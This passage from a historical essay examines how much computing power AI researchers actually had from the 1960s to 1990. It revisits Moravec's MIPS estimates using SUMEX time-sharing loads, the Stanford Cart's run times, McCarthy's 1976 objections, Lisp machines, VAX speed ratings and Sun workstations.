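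In the last two rows, the processor still executes 38,000 instructions per second for the user, but hand-written machine code could do the same work with far fewer, so the figures are not native speeds. These losses have little to do with the plateau, since someone with a personal workstation in 1990 also gave up speed by programming in a high-level language. The loss from time-sharing, by contrast, disappeared when researchers got their own machines.

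### Measured loads

Moravec did not say how many people he had in mind when he divided by ten, but SUMEX published figures for a machine with a similar role. Every 20 minutes, the centre recorded the number of jobs on the system and the load average, which is the number of jobs using or waiting for the processor. On Monday 19 May 1975 there were 18.5 jobs on average and about 31 at the busiest time, but the load average was only 2.4 over the day, with a peak of 7.7.

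SUMEX staff measured how load affected speed by timing how long several programs took to accumulate one minute of processor time. For small programs, the delay grew in proportion to the load average, so at a load of N each job got about 1/N of the processor. A load of 4 or 5 was common in the afternoon, typically with 25 to 30 jobs on the system. At that load a user got a quarter or a fifth of the KI-10, or 0.11 to 0.17 MIPS. System overhead took another 15 to 20 per cent, leaving about 0.1 to 0.15 MIPS.

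People found this hard to work with. SUMEX asked its users what the machine was like to use at different loads, and printed one reply it considered typical in its 1975 report. The user wrote that the machine was "Heaven" below a load of 1. Between 2 and 3, small Lisp problems were still practical, but larger ones took too long. Above 5, even a trivial demonstration was painful, because the computer could take seconds to display a typed character.

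Large programs slowed down more than their share of the processor alone would suggest. The operating system left about 380 pages of 512 words, or 0.9 megabytes, of memory for users. Each program could keep up to 150 pages in memory at once, so only two or three large programs fitted. When more were waiting, the system moved some out to a fast disk and brought them back later, at 5 to 10 milliseconds per page, or roughly a second for 150 pages. Lisp programs were affected most, since a single one could fill all 262,144 words that a PDP-10 program could address, more than the memory available to all users together. According to SUMEX, jobs that took several minutes on a quiet machine began to take tens of minutes on a busy one.

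Moravec's factor of ten is higher than SUMEX's usual afternoon load, but some machines were busier. Stanford's Institute for Mathematical Studies in the Social Sciences had a load average of 15 to 20 on its KA-10, which left each active job with about 0.02 MIPS. When the institute switched to a KI-10, which was 1.8 times as fast, the load from a similar mix of jobs fell to between 5 and 10. SUMEX explained that jobs finished sooner and left the queue, so fewer competed at any moment. Each active job then had around 0.09 MIPS, about four times as much as before, so a user's share grew by much more than the processor's speed.

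SUMEX's monthly totals also show how little computing a project had. Its largest user was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The project's members were connected for about 730 hours a month on average and used 46 hours of processor time, or 6 per cent of their connected time. At the KI-10's working speed, that is roughly 100 billion instructions a month. A 1 MIPS workstation could have executed them in a little over a day. DENDRAL's members might well have used more on a less crowded machine, though.

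Until the mid-1970s, each active user's share of computing power changed less than the hardware did. Eight people computing at once on Stanford's PDP-6 in 1966 would each have had about 0.03 MIPS, and ten people on a KA-10 a few years later would each have had 0.038. Newer processors then raised the share to between 0.1 and 0.15 MIPS at SUMEX in the afternoon, or 0.18 for each of ten active users on a KL-10. The computing power available for interactive work therefore did plateau for about ten years, but at around a thirtieth of the level Moravec later drew. A researcher who moved from any of these machines to a personal 1 MIPS workstation got between 5 and 30 times as much computing power.

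### Working at night and the Stanford Cart

Researchers who could work at odd hours did much better. SUMEX noted that many Lisp programmers, particularly students, came in during the evening and at night to get a less crowded machine. So many did this that the load on the evening of 19 May was still 3 or 4, most of it from Lisp. But the load averaged only 1.5 over all weekday hours in April 1975, compared with 3.7 at the afternoon peak, and it fell to almost nothing at the quietest times.

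A program with a KA-10 to itself for eight hours overnight could execute 11 billion instructions, compared with 1.1 billion for a program that had a tenth of the machine for an eight-hour day. On a KL-10, the overnight total was 52 billion. Moravec's figure of about 1 MIPS is reasonable for a program that ran alone and could wait until morning for its answer.

Moravec's own program was one of those that needed most of a machine. It ran on the laboratory's PDP-10 and steered a robot, the Stanford Cart, around obstacles using pictures from the cart's television camera. The program tracked objects from one picture to the next and estimated their distance from how far they appeared to shift. According to Moravec, each picture took several minutes of computing, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had improved the program, so one test took hours. He had many ideas for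 improving it that would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, and each test would then have taken days or weeks.

Moravec developed the Cart's control program from 1974 to 1979. According to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, the finished version mapped about 100 distinctive points around the robot, paused for about ten minutes for every metre of travel, and lost track of its position about every 20 metres. His doctoral thesis (Moravec, 1980) gave ten to fifteen minutes per metre and about five hours for a 20-metre indoor course, though he later gave the distance as 30 metres. An outdoor run ended when the Cart hit its third obstacle. Moravec partly blamed the shadows, which moved noticeably during the slow run.

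The finished program ran on the KL-10. In ten minutes at 1.8 MIPS, that processor executes about 1.1 billion instructions. This is an upper limit for the work per metre, because the pause included taking the pictures, and other users' programs may have had some of the processor's time. The same work would have taken very different times on the other machines of the period:

| Computing power available | MIPS | Time per metre | Time for 20 metres |
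|---|---|---|---|
| Whole KL-10 | 1.8 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Whole 1 MIPS workstation | 1 | 18 minutes | 6 hours |
| Whole KA-10 | 0.38 | 47 minutes | 16 hours |
| A tenth of a KL-10 | 0.18 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 hours |
| A tenth of a KA-10 | 0.038 | 8 hours | nearly 7 days |

Moravec's chart would show all five cases at roughly 1 MIPS, although the slowest is 47 times slower than the fastest. Someone testing a robot program could run one trial a night in the fastest case but only one a week in the slowest. Still, all five were far too slow for a useful robot. The Cart would have needed roughly 1,000 MIPS to move at one metre per second, about walking pace. Moravec's argument that robots needed much better hardware is convincing whichever figure for the PDP-10 is right.

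A night run would have taken almost twice as long on a 1 MIPS workstation as on a KL-10 with no other users. The workstation's advantage was that one person could use all of it all day.

### McCarthy's objections

Moravec thought that slow computers were a major reason for AI's disappointing progress, and that his colleagues had stopped saying so. In his essay he blamed this on wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and the fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. As a result, he wrote, AI researchers had settled for less powerful computers than they could have had. By his figures, the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a KA-10 and cost around $10 million, about 20 times the roughly $500,000 that a KA-10 system had cost new.

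McCarthy (1976) disagreed with much of this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He thought the field lacked ideas more than speed. He wrote that computers of the day, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also doubted that the ideas then current in AI would be enough even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the improvement Moravec wanted. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

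McCarthy's most specific objection used Moravec's own numbers. Moravec had timed a KA-10 subtracting the local average brightness from each point in a picture. It took at least 10 seconds for 65,536 points, which means about 160 seconds for a million. Moravec estimated that human vision applies about 1,000 operations like this to each million-point picture, so a KA-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, per picture. McCarthy replied that a KL-10 could do it in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time, so if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate the solution on one picture.

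This is a good argument against the claim, which McCarthy called "simply false", that researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force. Nobody knew which thousand operations to apply, or what to do with the results. The argument is weaker against Moravec's complaint about experiments. A finished program could process one picture in nine hours, but a test on 30 pictures would have occupied the entire KL-10 for eleven days, and finding the right operations would have taken many such tests. Moravec expected faster machines to help with this by letting researchers try competing methods and keep the ones that worked. He also doubted that the KA-10 had enough memory for a million-point picture.

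Moravec later described McCarthy's opinion as the usual one. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) recalled that most people in the AI laboratories believed 1 MIPS was enough for any human skill, given the right program. He thought this was defensible in the 1970s, when reasoning and game-playing programs performed at modest human levels. But he wrote that the few people in vision and robotics knew better, because a single picture could fill the computer's memory and take hours to analyze seriously. His 2004 recollections add that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy's own comments show that at least one leading researcher thought this way in 1976. The evidence that the view was common comes mostly from Moravec's memory, and he was hardly neutral, since he said in Hanson and Moravec (1998) that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake".

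Despite this attitude, people in McCarthy's own laboratory helped design a faster machine, the KL-10. Bell and colleagues credited four people there with its organisation and much of the groundwork for it, and DEC's engineers drew the entire design with a program the laboratory had written. SUMEX's managers also wanted a KL-10 as soon as DEC announced it, and gave up only when they learned the price. AI researchers seem to have spent years on older processors more because they lacked money than because they lacked interest in faster ones.

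## Lisp machines, 1974 to 1988

A Lisp machine is a single-user computer built to run the programming language Lisp efficiently. MIT's AI laboratory began designing one in 1974 because its PDP-10 was slow when many people used it and could not hold the largest Lisp programs. The first Lisp machines were only about as fast as a KA-10, so adding them to Moravec's chart would barely change its line. But each user had the whole machine, and a program could fill 64 times as many words of memory as on a KA-10.

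### Slow afternoons

Richard Greenblatt, who had written MIT's chess program, described the plan in a working paper, *The LISP Machine* (Greenblatt, 1974). The computer would serve one person at a time, cost about $70,000, and run programs as large as several million PDP-10 words. He wrote that it "runs the same speed at 3pm as 3am", whereas the speed of a shared PDP-10 such as SUMEX's depended heavily on the time of day.

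Three years later, the *LISP Machine Progress Report* (Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues, 1977) explained why time-sharing suited Lisp badly. Time-sharing depended on moving programs out to disk while their users typed or thought. But Lisp programmers increasingly used very large programs, such as advanced editors and debuggers, that required constant interaction and a lot of computing. The system could not bring these programs back from disk fast enough, and a busy PDP-10 spent much of its time moving pages between memory and disk. Larger processors and memories helped, but their cost rose faster than the benefit.

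On a single-user machine, a program keeps its place in memory while the user stops to think, and the user doesn't share the disk with anyone. Bawden and colleagues pointed out that a small, cheap disk could deliver data about as quickly as the large disks on time-sharing systems, because physical limits determined most of the access time.

### The 18-bit address limit

PDP-10 programs also ran out of addresses. A program refers to each word of memory by a number, and the PDP-10 allowed 18 bits for that number. The size of the largest possible program follows from this:

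- 2¹⁸ = 262,144 words
- 262,144 × 36 bits = 9,437,184 bits
- 9,437,184 ÷ 8 = 1,179,648 bytes, or about 1.2 megabytes

Neither more memory nor a faster processor raised the limit on program size. A program could not address the extra memory, and at first even the KL-10 could not run a larger program.

By 1977, two well-known programs, Macsyma for symbolic algebra and LUNAR for answering English questions from a database, were too large to fit entirely in a PDP-10's address space, according to Bawden and colleagues. They expected future programs that understood English to be five or ten times too large.

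DEC later lengthened the addresses on some KL-10s. By 1981 its operating system allowed 23-bit addresses, enough for about 8.4 million words, or 32 times as many as before. But two of the longer addresses did not fit in one word, so Lisp needed two words for each pair, and a program could hold only 16 times as many pairs. A programmer adapting Lisp at Rutgers University expected compiled programs to take 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Many people also still had to share the computer.

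### The machines

MIT's first Lisp machine, the CONS, was running in 1976. It had 32-bit words and 24-bit addresses, so a program could refer to 16.8 million words, or 67 megabytes. This was virtual memory, meaning the machine kept the whole program on disk and copied pages into main memory as the program needed them.

Main memory was much smaller. A CONS typically had 65,536 words (0.26 megabytes), less than the 0.35 megabytes that SUMEX let one program keep in memory in 1975. The CONS's main memory took about 1 microsecond to respond and its disk about 25 milliseconds, 25,000 times as long. The larger address space made big programs possible, but a program that often needed pages from the disk would have been very slow.

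The CADR replaced the CONS in 1978. *CADR* (Knight, Moon and colleagues, 1979) describes a processor with the same 24-bit virtual addresses and room for up to 17 megabytes of main memory. People from the laboratory then founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. (LMI), which both sold versions of the CADR. Symbolics called its version the LM-2. The *LM-2 Specifications* list 65,536 pages of 256 words, or 16.8 million words, which is the number that 24-bit addresses can reach.

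Symbolics then designed the 3600 family from scratch, with 28-bit addresses, enough for about 1.07 gigabytes of data. LMI's Lambda of 1983 stayed closer to MIT's design. Creeger's *Lisp Machines Come Out Of The Lab* (1983) called it a direct descendant of the CONS, with improvements for Lisp and a new system of connections that could link several processors. Texas Instruments licensed the Lambda design and sold its own version as the Explorer.

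Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed another line of machines for Interlisp, the version of Lisp that SUMEX and many other PDP-10 sites used. The Dolphin came out in 1979 and the Dandelion in 1981. The Dorado was larger and faster. The Dolphin and the Dorado each had about a megabyte of main memory.

| Machine | Year | Price | Main memory (megabytes) | Address space (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
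| SUMEX's KI-10, shared | 1975 | about $970,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CONS | 1976 | about $80,000 if sold commercially | 0.26, expandable to about 4 | 67 |
| CADR | 1978 | about $50,000 | 17 at most | 67 |
| Xerox Dolphin and Dorado | by 1981 | – | about 1 | 8 to 34 |
| Symbolics LM-2 | 1981 | about $70,000 | – | 67 |
| Symbolics 3650 | 1986 | $65,900 | 4, expandable to 32 | 1,074 |

The price of the 3650 comes from the company's announcement, which accompanies the Computer History Museum's *Symbolics 3650* photograph. That price was for the smallest configuration, with a 386-megabyte disk. *The Symbolics Lisp Machine Family* (1986) gives the larger memory size.

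Greenblatt planned on a price of $70,000 in 1974, and Symbolics charged almost the same in 1986 for a machine with 16 times as much main memory as a typical CONS. DEC had priced the PDP-10 in the same way.

### Why one instruction could do the work of several

Lisp machines are hard to rate in MIPS because their instructions did unusually large amounts of work. One reason was microcode, the simple steps stored inside the processor that carry out each instruction. On the CADR, one microcode step might add two numbers or pick out part of a word. The Lisp compiler normally produced 16-bit instructions designed for Lisp, each of which the microcode carried out in a series of steps.

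On a Lisp machine, a single 16-bit instruction could fetch a variable, check that it held a list, take the list's second element, and pass the result to another function. According to Bawden and colleagues, a PDP-10 needed several instructions for this. Lisp-machine programs were also more compact, so a megabyte of memory held more code than it did on a PDP-10. Deutsch's *A LISP Machine with Very Compact Programs*, which described an earlier Xerox design, claimed a saving of two to five times over conventional compiled code. Greenblatt expected a factor of nearly three.

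The machines also used tagged data, which means that every value in memory carried a few extra bits giving its type. A Lisp variable can hold a whole number, a fraction, a list or anything else, so the computer has to find out what it holds before adding to it. With full checking, a compiled program on an ordinary computer has to add two numbers roughly as follows:

1. Test whether the first value is a small whole number.
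2. Test whether the second value is one too.
3. Add them.
4. Check that the result is not too large.
5. Mark the result as a whole number.

Each of these five steps normally takes at least one instruction, but the Symbolics 3600 did all five in a single instruction. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) explains that the processor added the values as if they were whole numbers while other circuits checked the tags. If the tags showed another type, the processor discarded the sum and handled the values differently. The tags increased memory use by about 10 per cent.

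Programmers on ordinary computers often left out the checks for speed, but a mistake might then produce a wrong answer instead of an error message. The five-to-one advantage therefore applies only to programs that kept the checks, and part of it went into safety rather than into solving the problem sooner.

It is also unclear which instructions to count. If one Lisp instruction did the work of three on a PDP-10, a Lisp machine running at 0.13 native MIPS would match a KA-10 at 0.38. Counting microcode steps instead would give a much higher rate for the same machine. Bawden and colleagues planned a compiler that would translate parts of a program into microcode. They expected those parts to run about 20 times faster at best and no faster at worst.

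According to Symbolics (1985), the 3600 executed most simple Lisp instructions in one cycle of 180 to 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or 4 to 5.6 million per second. But Moon reports that calling a function and returning from it took almost 20 cycles. At 200 nanoseconds per cycle, the machine could make only about 250,000 calls per second. Its native speed could therefore range from about 0.25 to 5 MIPS, depending on the program.

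The relative MIPS rating is no more settled. Moon compared the Symbolics 3640, a 3600-family machine, with the VAX-11/780, the 1 MIPS reference machine. His figures put the 3640 at about 0.5 MIPS on a Fortran test and at either 1.75 or 3.9 MIPS on a Lisp test, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX ran. Moon worked for Symbolics, but he warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously, and he left the 3640's safety checks on but ran the VAX without them. A rating of 1 MIPS is as reasonable as any for the 3640, but it could be too low by a factor of four for Lisp or too high by a factor of two for Fortran.

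### How many researchers had one

Lisp machines were rare until the mid-1980s. In August 1977 MIT had one prototype and planned to build seven more for its AI laboratory. By March 1981 about 22 CADRs were in service at MIT, Xerox and LMI, and almost all the Lisp work at MIT's AI laboratory had moved to them from the PDP-10.

The number of Lisp machines grew quickly once companies began producing them commercially. Symbolics made about 100 LM-2s, and LMI sold about 200 Lambdas. Symbolics had installed more than 1,500 systems by the autumn of 1985, and all manufacturers together had built perhaps 7,000 by 1988.

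Many of these were not used for AI research. Symbolics also sold its computers for uses such as chip design, financial analysis and film animation. If a third of the 7,000 went to research laboratories and two people used each one, about 4,700 researchers had regular access to a Lisp machine in 1988. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true number could easily be half or double that. At two people per machine, all the CADRs of 1981 would have had only 44 users, not counting people with Xerox machines. The typical AI researcher was therefore still sharing a computer in 1981, though some at MIT and Xerox were not.

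Researchers at MIT shared a pool of single-user machines instead of each having their own. The processors stood in a machine room, apart from the screens and keyboards in people's offices. A user who logged in got a processor and kept it until logging out. Bawden and colleagues expected that there might be fewer processors than terminals, depending on what the laboratory could afford. When every processor was in use, the next person had to wait.

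With a pool of Lisp machines instead of time-sharing, some SUMEX users would have had faster access to computing, but others would have had to wait. The $970,000 SUMEX had spent on its KI-10 system would have bought 12 Lisp machines at $80,000 each. If each ran at a KA-10's speed, together they would have had about 4.6 MIPS, roughly seven times the working speed of the KI-10. But SUMEX had about 31 jobs on its system at the busiest time, so with one person to a machine, more than half of those users would have found no machine free. The 12 machines would still have had more than enough capacity for the computing people were doing, because no more than about eight jobs needed the processor at once.

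Some laboratories may have paid less than the list price. *Performance of Two Common Lisp Programs On Several Systems* (Acuff, 1989) tested 22 versions of Lisp to help Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory evaluate computers. The laboratory got its equipment mainly through federal grants and gifts from manufacturers.

### What one person gained

The best evidence for the CONS's speed comes from two programs that MIT moved from the PDP-10. LUNAR ran about three times as fast on the CONS as on a KA-10, and Macsyma ran at about the same speed on both. DEC rated the KA-10 at 0.38 MIPS, so the CONS was equivalent to a PDP-10 running at 0.4 to 1.1 MIPS. Xerox's Dolphin was slightly faster than a KA-10 with a single user.

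These comparisons leave out the main advantage of a CONS, which was that its user didn't have to share it. MIT measured elapsed time on the CONS, including any waiting for its disk, but only processor time on the KA-10. A KA-10 user who got a tenth of the processor would have waited about ten times as long for Macsyma as someone with a CONS, and about 30 times as long for LUNAR. The gain was smaller over a less crowded computer. A CONS offered between 2.5 and 11 times the 0.1 to 0.15 MIPS that a SUMEX user typically got in the afternoon. Someone used to working alone on a KA-10 at night might have gained no speed, only the freedom to work in the daytime.

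The Symbolics 3600 again increased the computing speed available to a single user. Symbolics said that other Lisp machines took two or three cycles for simple instructions that the 3600 did in one. If the cycles were about equally long, the 3600 was two to three times as fast as a CADR on those instructions, though the gain would have been smaller on complicated ones.

Memory grew more than speed did. In 1975, a large program at SUMEX could keep at most 0.35 megabytes in main memory, and it often lost that space to other users. The smallest Symbolics 3650 of 1986 had 4 megabytes for one person, about 12 times as much, and the largest had 32 megabytes, nearly 100 times as much. The address space grew about 900-fold, from 1.2 megabytes to 1.07 gigabytes, though probably few programs used all of it. These increases do not fit Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS very well. By that rule, a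 computer with 32 megabytes should run at 32 MIPS, several times the 3600's speed even on simple instructions.

### The gap in Moravec's account

Moravec's 1998 article moves from VAXes to Sun workstations without mentioning Lisp machines. Adding them would not raise his line much. The CONS was about as fast as a KA-10, and the 3640 was within a factor of four of a VAX, so both belong close to 1 MIPS on his logarithmic chart.

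One MIPS was even a target for personal computers. In 1981, Carnegie Mellon's Spice project set out to replace the department's time-shared computers with personal ones, each with at least 1 MIPS, a megabyte of main memory and a 100-megabyte disk. The project's members thought that, of the machines then available, only MIT's Lisp machine and perhaps the Dorado came close. They argued that computers had become so cheap compared with skilled people that it no longer made sense to save computing time by using more of people's time. For them, 1 MIPS per person was a large improvement over a share of a PDP-10.

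Lisp machines do change the history of cost, because AI researchers did not always have to accept cheaper computers. In 1986 the cheapest 3650 cost more than six times the $10,000 that Moravec gives for a Sun-3, and it served one person at a time. SUMEX's system had cost about $31,000 for each job it ran at peak load. Laboratories that bought Lisp machines therefore spent more per simultaneous user than SUMEX had, and some people still had to wait for a free machine.

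Laboratories that could afford Lisp machines in the 1980s worked at speeds near 1 MIPS partly by choice, since they could have bought more processor speed for the same money. Moon conceded that ordinary computers would always be "a couple of years ahead" in cycle time and in price per cycle, because they sold in much larger numbers. At the rate Moravec gives for the 1980s, a doubling every 18 months, a two-year lag meant about 40% as much processor speed for the money. The loss on a complete system was smaller, since the processor usually made up less than a quarter of the cost. Buyers accepted that loss in return for more memory, better programming tools and a machine to themselves.

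## VAX computers and workstations, 1978 to 1990

Many AI groups bought general-purpose computers instead of Lisp machines, mostly shared VAXes in the early 1980s and later workstations from Sun and DEC. Moravec puts both the VAX and the Sun-3 workstation at about 1 MIPS. The VAX figure is true by definition, because computer makers used the VAX-11/780 as their unit of speed, but the Sun-3 was nearly twice as fast. By 1989 a workstation in the same price range ran at 10 MIPS, but the typical AI researcher probably did not have one until 1990 or 1991.

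### How the VAX-11/780 became a one-MIPS machine

DEC began delivering the VAX-11/780 in 1978. Its 1 MIPS rating came from a comparison with an IBM mainframe, not from a count of its instructions. According to *The SPEC Benchmarks*, an online guide to computer speed tests, the VAX performed about as well as IBM's System/370 model 158-3, which was reputed to be a 1 MIPS machine. In *Lorinda Cherry*, a mailing list message, Winalski (2022) recalled that the two performed almost equally on real applications, although the VAX executed only about 500,000 instructions per second. McCallum rates the IBM machine lower, at 0.73 of the VAX's speed.

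Two DEC engineers later measured the VAX's instruction rate. Emer and Clark, in *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780* (1984), attached a counter that recorded how often the processor carried out each step of its microcode, without slowing it down. They ran the counter for about an hour on each of five workloads. Two came from machines in ordinary use at DEC, with about 15 and 30 people logged in, and three came from equipment that imitated 32 to 40 users. The average instruction took 10.6 cycles of 200 nanoseconds each:

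- 10.6 × 200 nanoseconds = 2,120 nanoseconds, or 2.12 microseconds per instruction
- 1,000,000 ÷ 2.12 = about 472,000 instructions per second
- 472,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = about 0.47 native MIPS

The rate depended heavily on the mix of instructions. Simple instructions, such as moves and additions, made up 84 per cent of the total and took just over one cycle to execute, not counting the time to decode them and fetch their data. Procedure call and return instructions took about 45 cycles, so they used 14 per cent of the time despite making up only 3 per cent of the total. Lisp programs call functions often, so a VAX could have run them at well below 0.47 native MIPS if the Lisp compiler used these slow instructions.

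If Winalski is right that the VAX kept up with a machine executing twice as many instructions, each VAX instruction did about twice as much work. A single instruction could use up to six pieces of data, in memory or in registers.

*MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a textbook supplement, reports that people widely believed the 1 MIPS figure for four years before Emer's measurement corrected it. Even after the correction, people kept counting the VAX-11/780's speed as 1 MIPS. When later VAXes executed 3 million instructions per second, people called them 6 MIPS machines because they were six times as fast.

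### Dhrystone and SPEC

Makers of other computers rated their machines in relative MIPS, as multiples of the VAX-11/780's speed. If the VAX took 60 seconds to run a test program and a new machine took 12, the new machine was rated at 5 MIPS. Michael Slater wrote in an editorial on speed ratings that Dhrystone quickly became the most widely used test, and that "VAX MIPS" came to usually mean speed on Dhrystone.

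Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone in 1984 as an artificial program with a typical mix of operations on whole numbers and text. The VAX-11/780 completed 1,757 rounds of it per second, so a machine that completed 17,570 rated 10 MIPS. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* lists several weaknesses in Dhrystone. The program fit in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, so it did not test main memory. Compilers could also use tricks to shorten the program.

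Some companies instead quoted peak speeds, based on the most favourable instructions possible. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* gives the example of the i860 processor, which Intel announced in 1989 with a peak of 150 million operations per second. A rival computer with an R3000 processor had a peak of 33 million. But when i860 systems became available for testing in 1991, the R3000 machine was about 15 per cent faster on a set of real programs.

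Those programs came from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which Sun, Hewlett-Packard and two other companies founded in 1988. Its first test suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs, including a Lisp interpreter. For each program, SPEC divided the VAX-11/780's running time by the new machine's. The VAX took 1,481.5 seconds on a test that compiled a program, so a machine that finished in 148 seconds scored 10. The overall score, called the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product).

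Dhrystone ratings and SPEC scores therefore used the same reference machine but differed for nearly every other computer. *The SPEC Benchmarks* reports an analysis of 32 systems in which the Dhrystone rating was typically 1.39 times the SPEC score for whole-number programs. A machine that scored 10 on SPEC would usually have a Dhrystone rating of about 14 MIPS. This is probably because the VAX was unusually slow at Dhrystone compared with real programs, which raised the Dhrystone ratings of later machines. The guide suggests that calling the VAX a 1.39 MIPS machine would be more accurate.

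The VAX-11/780 therefore has at least four ratings:

| Method | Rating of the VAX-11/780 in MIPS |
|---|---|
| Instructions counted under time-sharing | 0.47 |
| Unit of relative MIPS | 1 |
| Adjusted to match later machines' Dhrystone ratings | 1.39 |
| Nordhaus's estimate | 6.4 |

The highest figure is nearly 14 times the lowest. Even without Nordhaus's figure, which seems to be an outlier, the highest is three times the lowest. A chart that mixed these methods could show growth, decline or a flat line for machines of equal speed.

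### VAXes in AI laboratories

A laboratory that replaced a KL-10 with a VAX gained no speed and may have lost a third. McCallum's table includes one comparison in which the KL-10 is 1.47 times as fast as the VAX, and another, from 1980, in which the two are practically equal. By instruction count the drop looks much larger, from 1.8 MIPS to 0.47. A laboratory that replaced a KA-10, which McCallum rates at 0.2, got a machine five times as fast.

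The VAX did offer more room for large programs. Its 32-bit addresses could in principle refer to 4.3 gigabytes, compared with 1.2 megabytes on a KA-10. Main memory was much smaller than the address space. DEC offered one complete VAX-11/780 system with 256 kilobytes of memory, 56 megabytes of disk and connections for eight terminals. Eight simultaneous users would have had 32 kilobytes each, including whatever the operating system needed. The machines that Emer and Clark measured had 8 megabytes each, or about 0.3 to 0.5 megabytes for each person logged in.

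A system with eight terminal lines was clearly meant to be shared. Emer and Clark described their machine, with 15 users, as relatively lightly loaded. Neither of the machines in ordinary use belonged to an AI group, but SUMEX's records allow a rough estimate of each user's share of the processor. At SUMEX, about an eighth of the jobs needed the processor at any moment on average, and about a quarter did at the busiest times. With 15 to 30 people on a VAX, that would mean two to eight active programs, each getting 0.13 to 0.5 relative MIPS. For many users, this would have been little better than what they got from SUMEX's KI-10 in the afternoon.

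Moravec's price of $100,000 is too low for a VAX-11/780 in the early 1980s. McCallum lists that model at $500,000 in 1979, $184,000 in 1983 and $145,000 in 1985. The smaller VAX-11/750 cost $84,900 in 1983, but it ran at only 0.65 MIPS. Moravec seems to have combined the price of one model with the speed of the other. His claim that "many groups" bought VAXes rests on his own recollection, and he gives no count.

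The falling price does support his idea of dilution. DEC had used better electronics to make each new PDP-10 faster at about the same price. It kept the VAX-11/780 at the same speed and was selling it for 71 per cent less after six years, although the 1979 system may have included more equipment. Faster machines were available. In 1985 DEC's VAX 8600 ran at 4.2 MIPS and cost $350,000. In 1983 Data General had offered 2.2 MIPS for $211,000, only $27,000 more than a VAX-11/780. An AI group that bought the VAX instead gave up more than half the speed, presumably because it wanted the software that ran on a VAX.

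### How fast the Sun-3 was

A workstation gave one person a whole processor, and a research group could afford to buy several. Sun's second generation, the Sun-2, appeared in 1983, too early for the SPEC tests. It used a Motorola 68010 processor running at 10 megahertz (million ticks per second). The first Apple Macintosh, which McCallum rates at 0.5 MIPS, had a closely related processor running at 7.7 megahertz. Scaling by clock rate puts the Sun-2 at about 0.65 MIPS, or two thirds the speed of a VAX, though its memory and other hardware could have made it faster or slower.

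The Sun-3 followed in 1985. The best independent figure for its speed comes from *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast As Hardware?* (Ousterhout, 1989), which gives rough MIPS ratings for work with whole numbers. The paper rates the Sun-3/75 at 1.8 and the MicroVAX II, a small VAX, at 0.9.

SPEC scores for similar computers support this. DiMarco (1994) collected scores from manufacturers and online posts in *SPECmark table*, and warned that nobody had verified them. The table has no Sun-3, but it lists a SPECmark of 1.6 for a Hewlett-Packard workstation with a 16.67-megahertz Motorola 68030. The Sun-3/75 used the 68030's predecessor, the 68020, at the same clock rate, so its SPECmark was probably no higher. The difference from Ousterhout's 1.8 is unimportant, since the SPECmark also tested arithmetic with fractions.

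Other Sun-3 models were faster. In DiMarco's table, a Hewlett-Packard machine with a 33-megahertz 68030 scores 3.0, so speed rose almost in proportion to the clock rate. The fastest 68020-based Sun-3s ran at 25 megahertz, which would put them at roughly 2.5 MIPS. Moravec's figure of about 1 MIPS is therefore too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, depending on the model. Nordhaus's figure of 2.1 for the Sun-3 is not further support, because he rates the VAX at 6.4 and so must be using a different scale.

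The price is harder to check, because McCallum does not list a Sun-3. Two comparable machines cost more than Moravec's $10,000. A Charles River computer with a 68000 processor cost $16,000 in 1983, and an AT&T machine rated at 1.04 MIPS cost about $21,000 in 1985. Moravec's later recollection of "tens of thousands of dollars" may be more accurate for the mid-1980s, and $10,000 may be more realistic for the late 1980s.

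Even at $20,000 each, workstations offered far more computing for the money than a shared VAX. In 1985 a laboratory with $145,000 could buy either one VAX-11/780, whose users would share 1 MIPS, or seven Sun-3s with a total of about 12.6 MIPS. Moravec's line would hardly rise with the Sun-3s, but a researcher who had been getting 0.13 to 0.5 MIPS on a VAX would have 1.8, about 4 to 14 times as much.

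### The machines of 1987 to 1990

Workstation speed rose sharply when manufacturers switched to processors with reduced instruction sets. Sun did this in 1987 with the Sun-4, which used the SPARC processor design. DEC followed in 1989 with DECstations that used processors from MIPS Computer Systems.

| Machine | Introduced | Relative MIPS | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | 1978 | 1 | $145,000 in 1985 |
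| Sun-2 | 1983 | about 0.65 | – |
| Sun-3/75 | 1985 | 1.6 to 1.8 | about $10,000, according to Moravec |
| Sun-4/280 | 1987 | 8 to 9 | – |
| DECstation 2100 | 1989 | 7.5 | – |
| DECstation 3100 | 1989 | 10 to 13 | – |
| SPARCstation 1 | 1989 | 10 | $8,995 |
| SPARCstation 2 | 1990 | 25 | – |

The ranges come from different methods. The DECstation 3100 had a SPECmark of 10.1, while Ousterhout estimated it at 13 MIPS. He estimated the Sun-4 at 9 MIPS. *RISC MIPS*, an online post written at Rutgers University in September 1989, reports that many users of a Sun computer, apparently a Sun-4, had come to think that 8 MIPS was typical for real tasks and 6 for Fortran programs. Early tests had suggested a higher figure. The post recommends multiplying Sun's own ratings by 0.8, which implies that Sun had rated this machine at about 10 MIPS.

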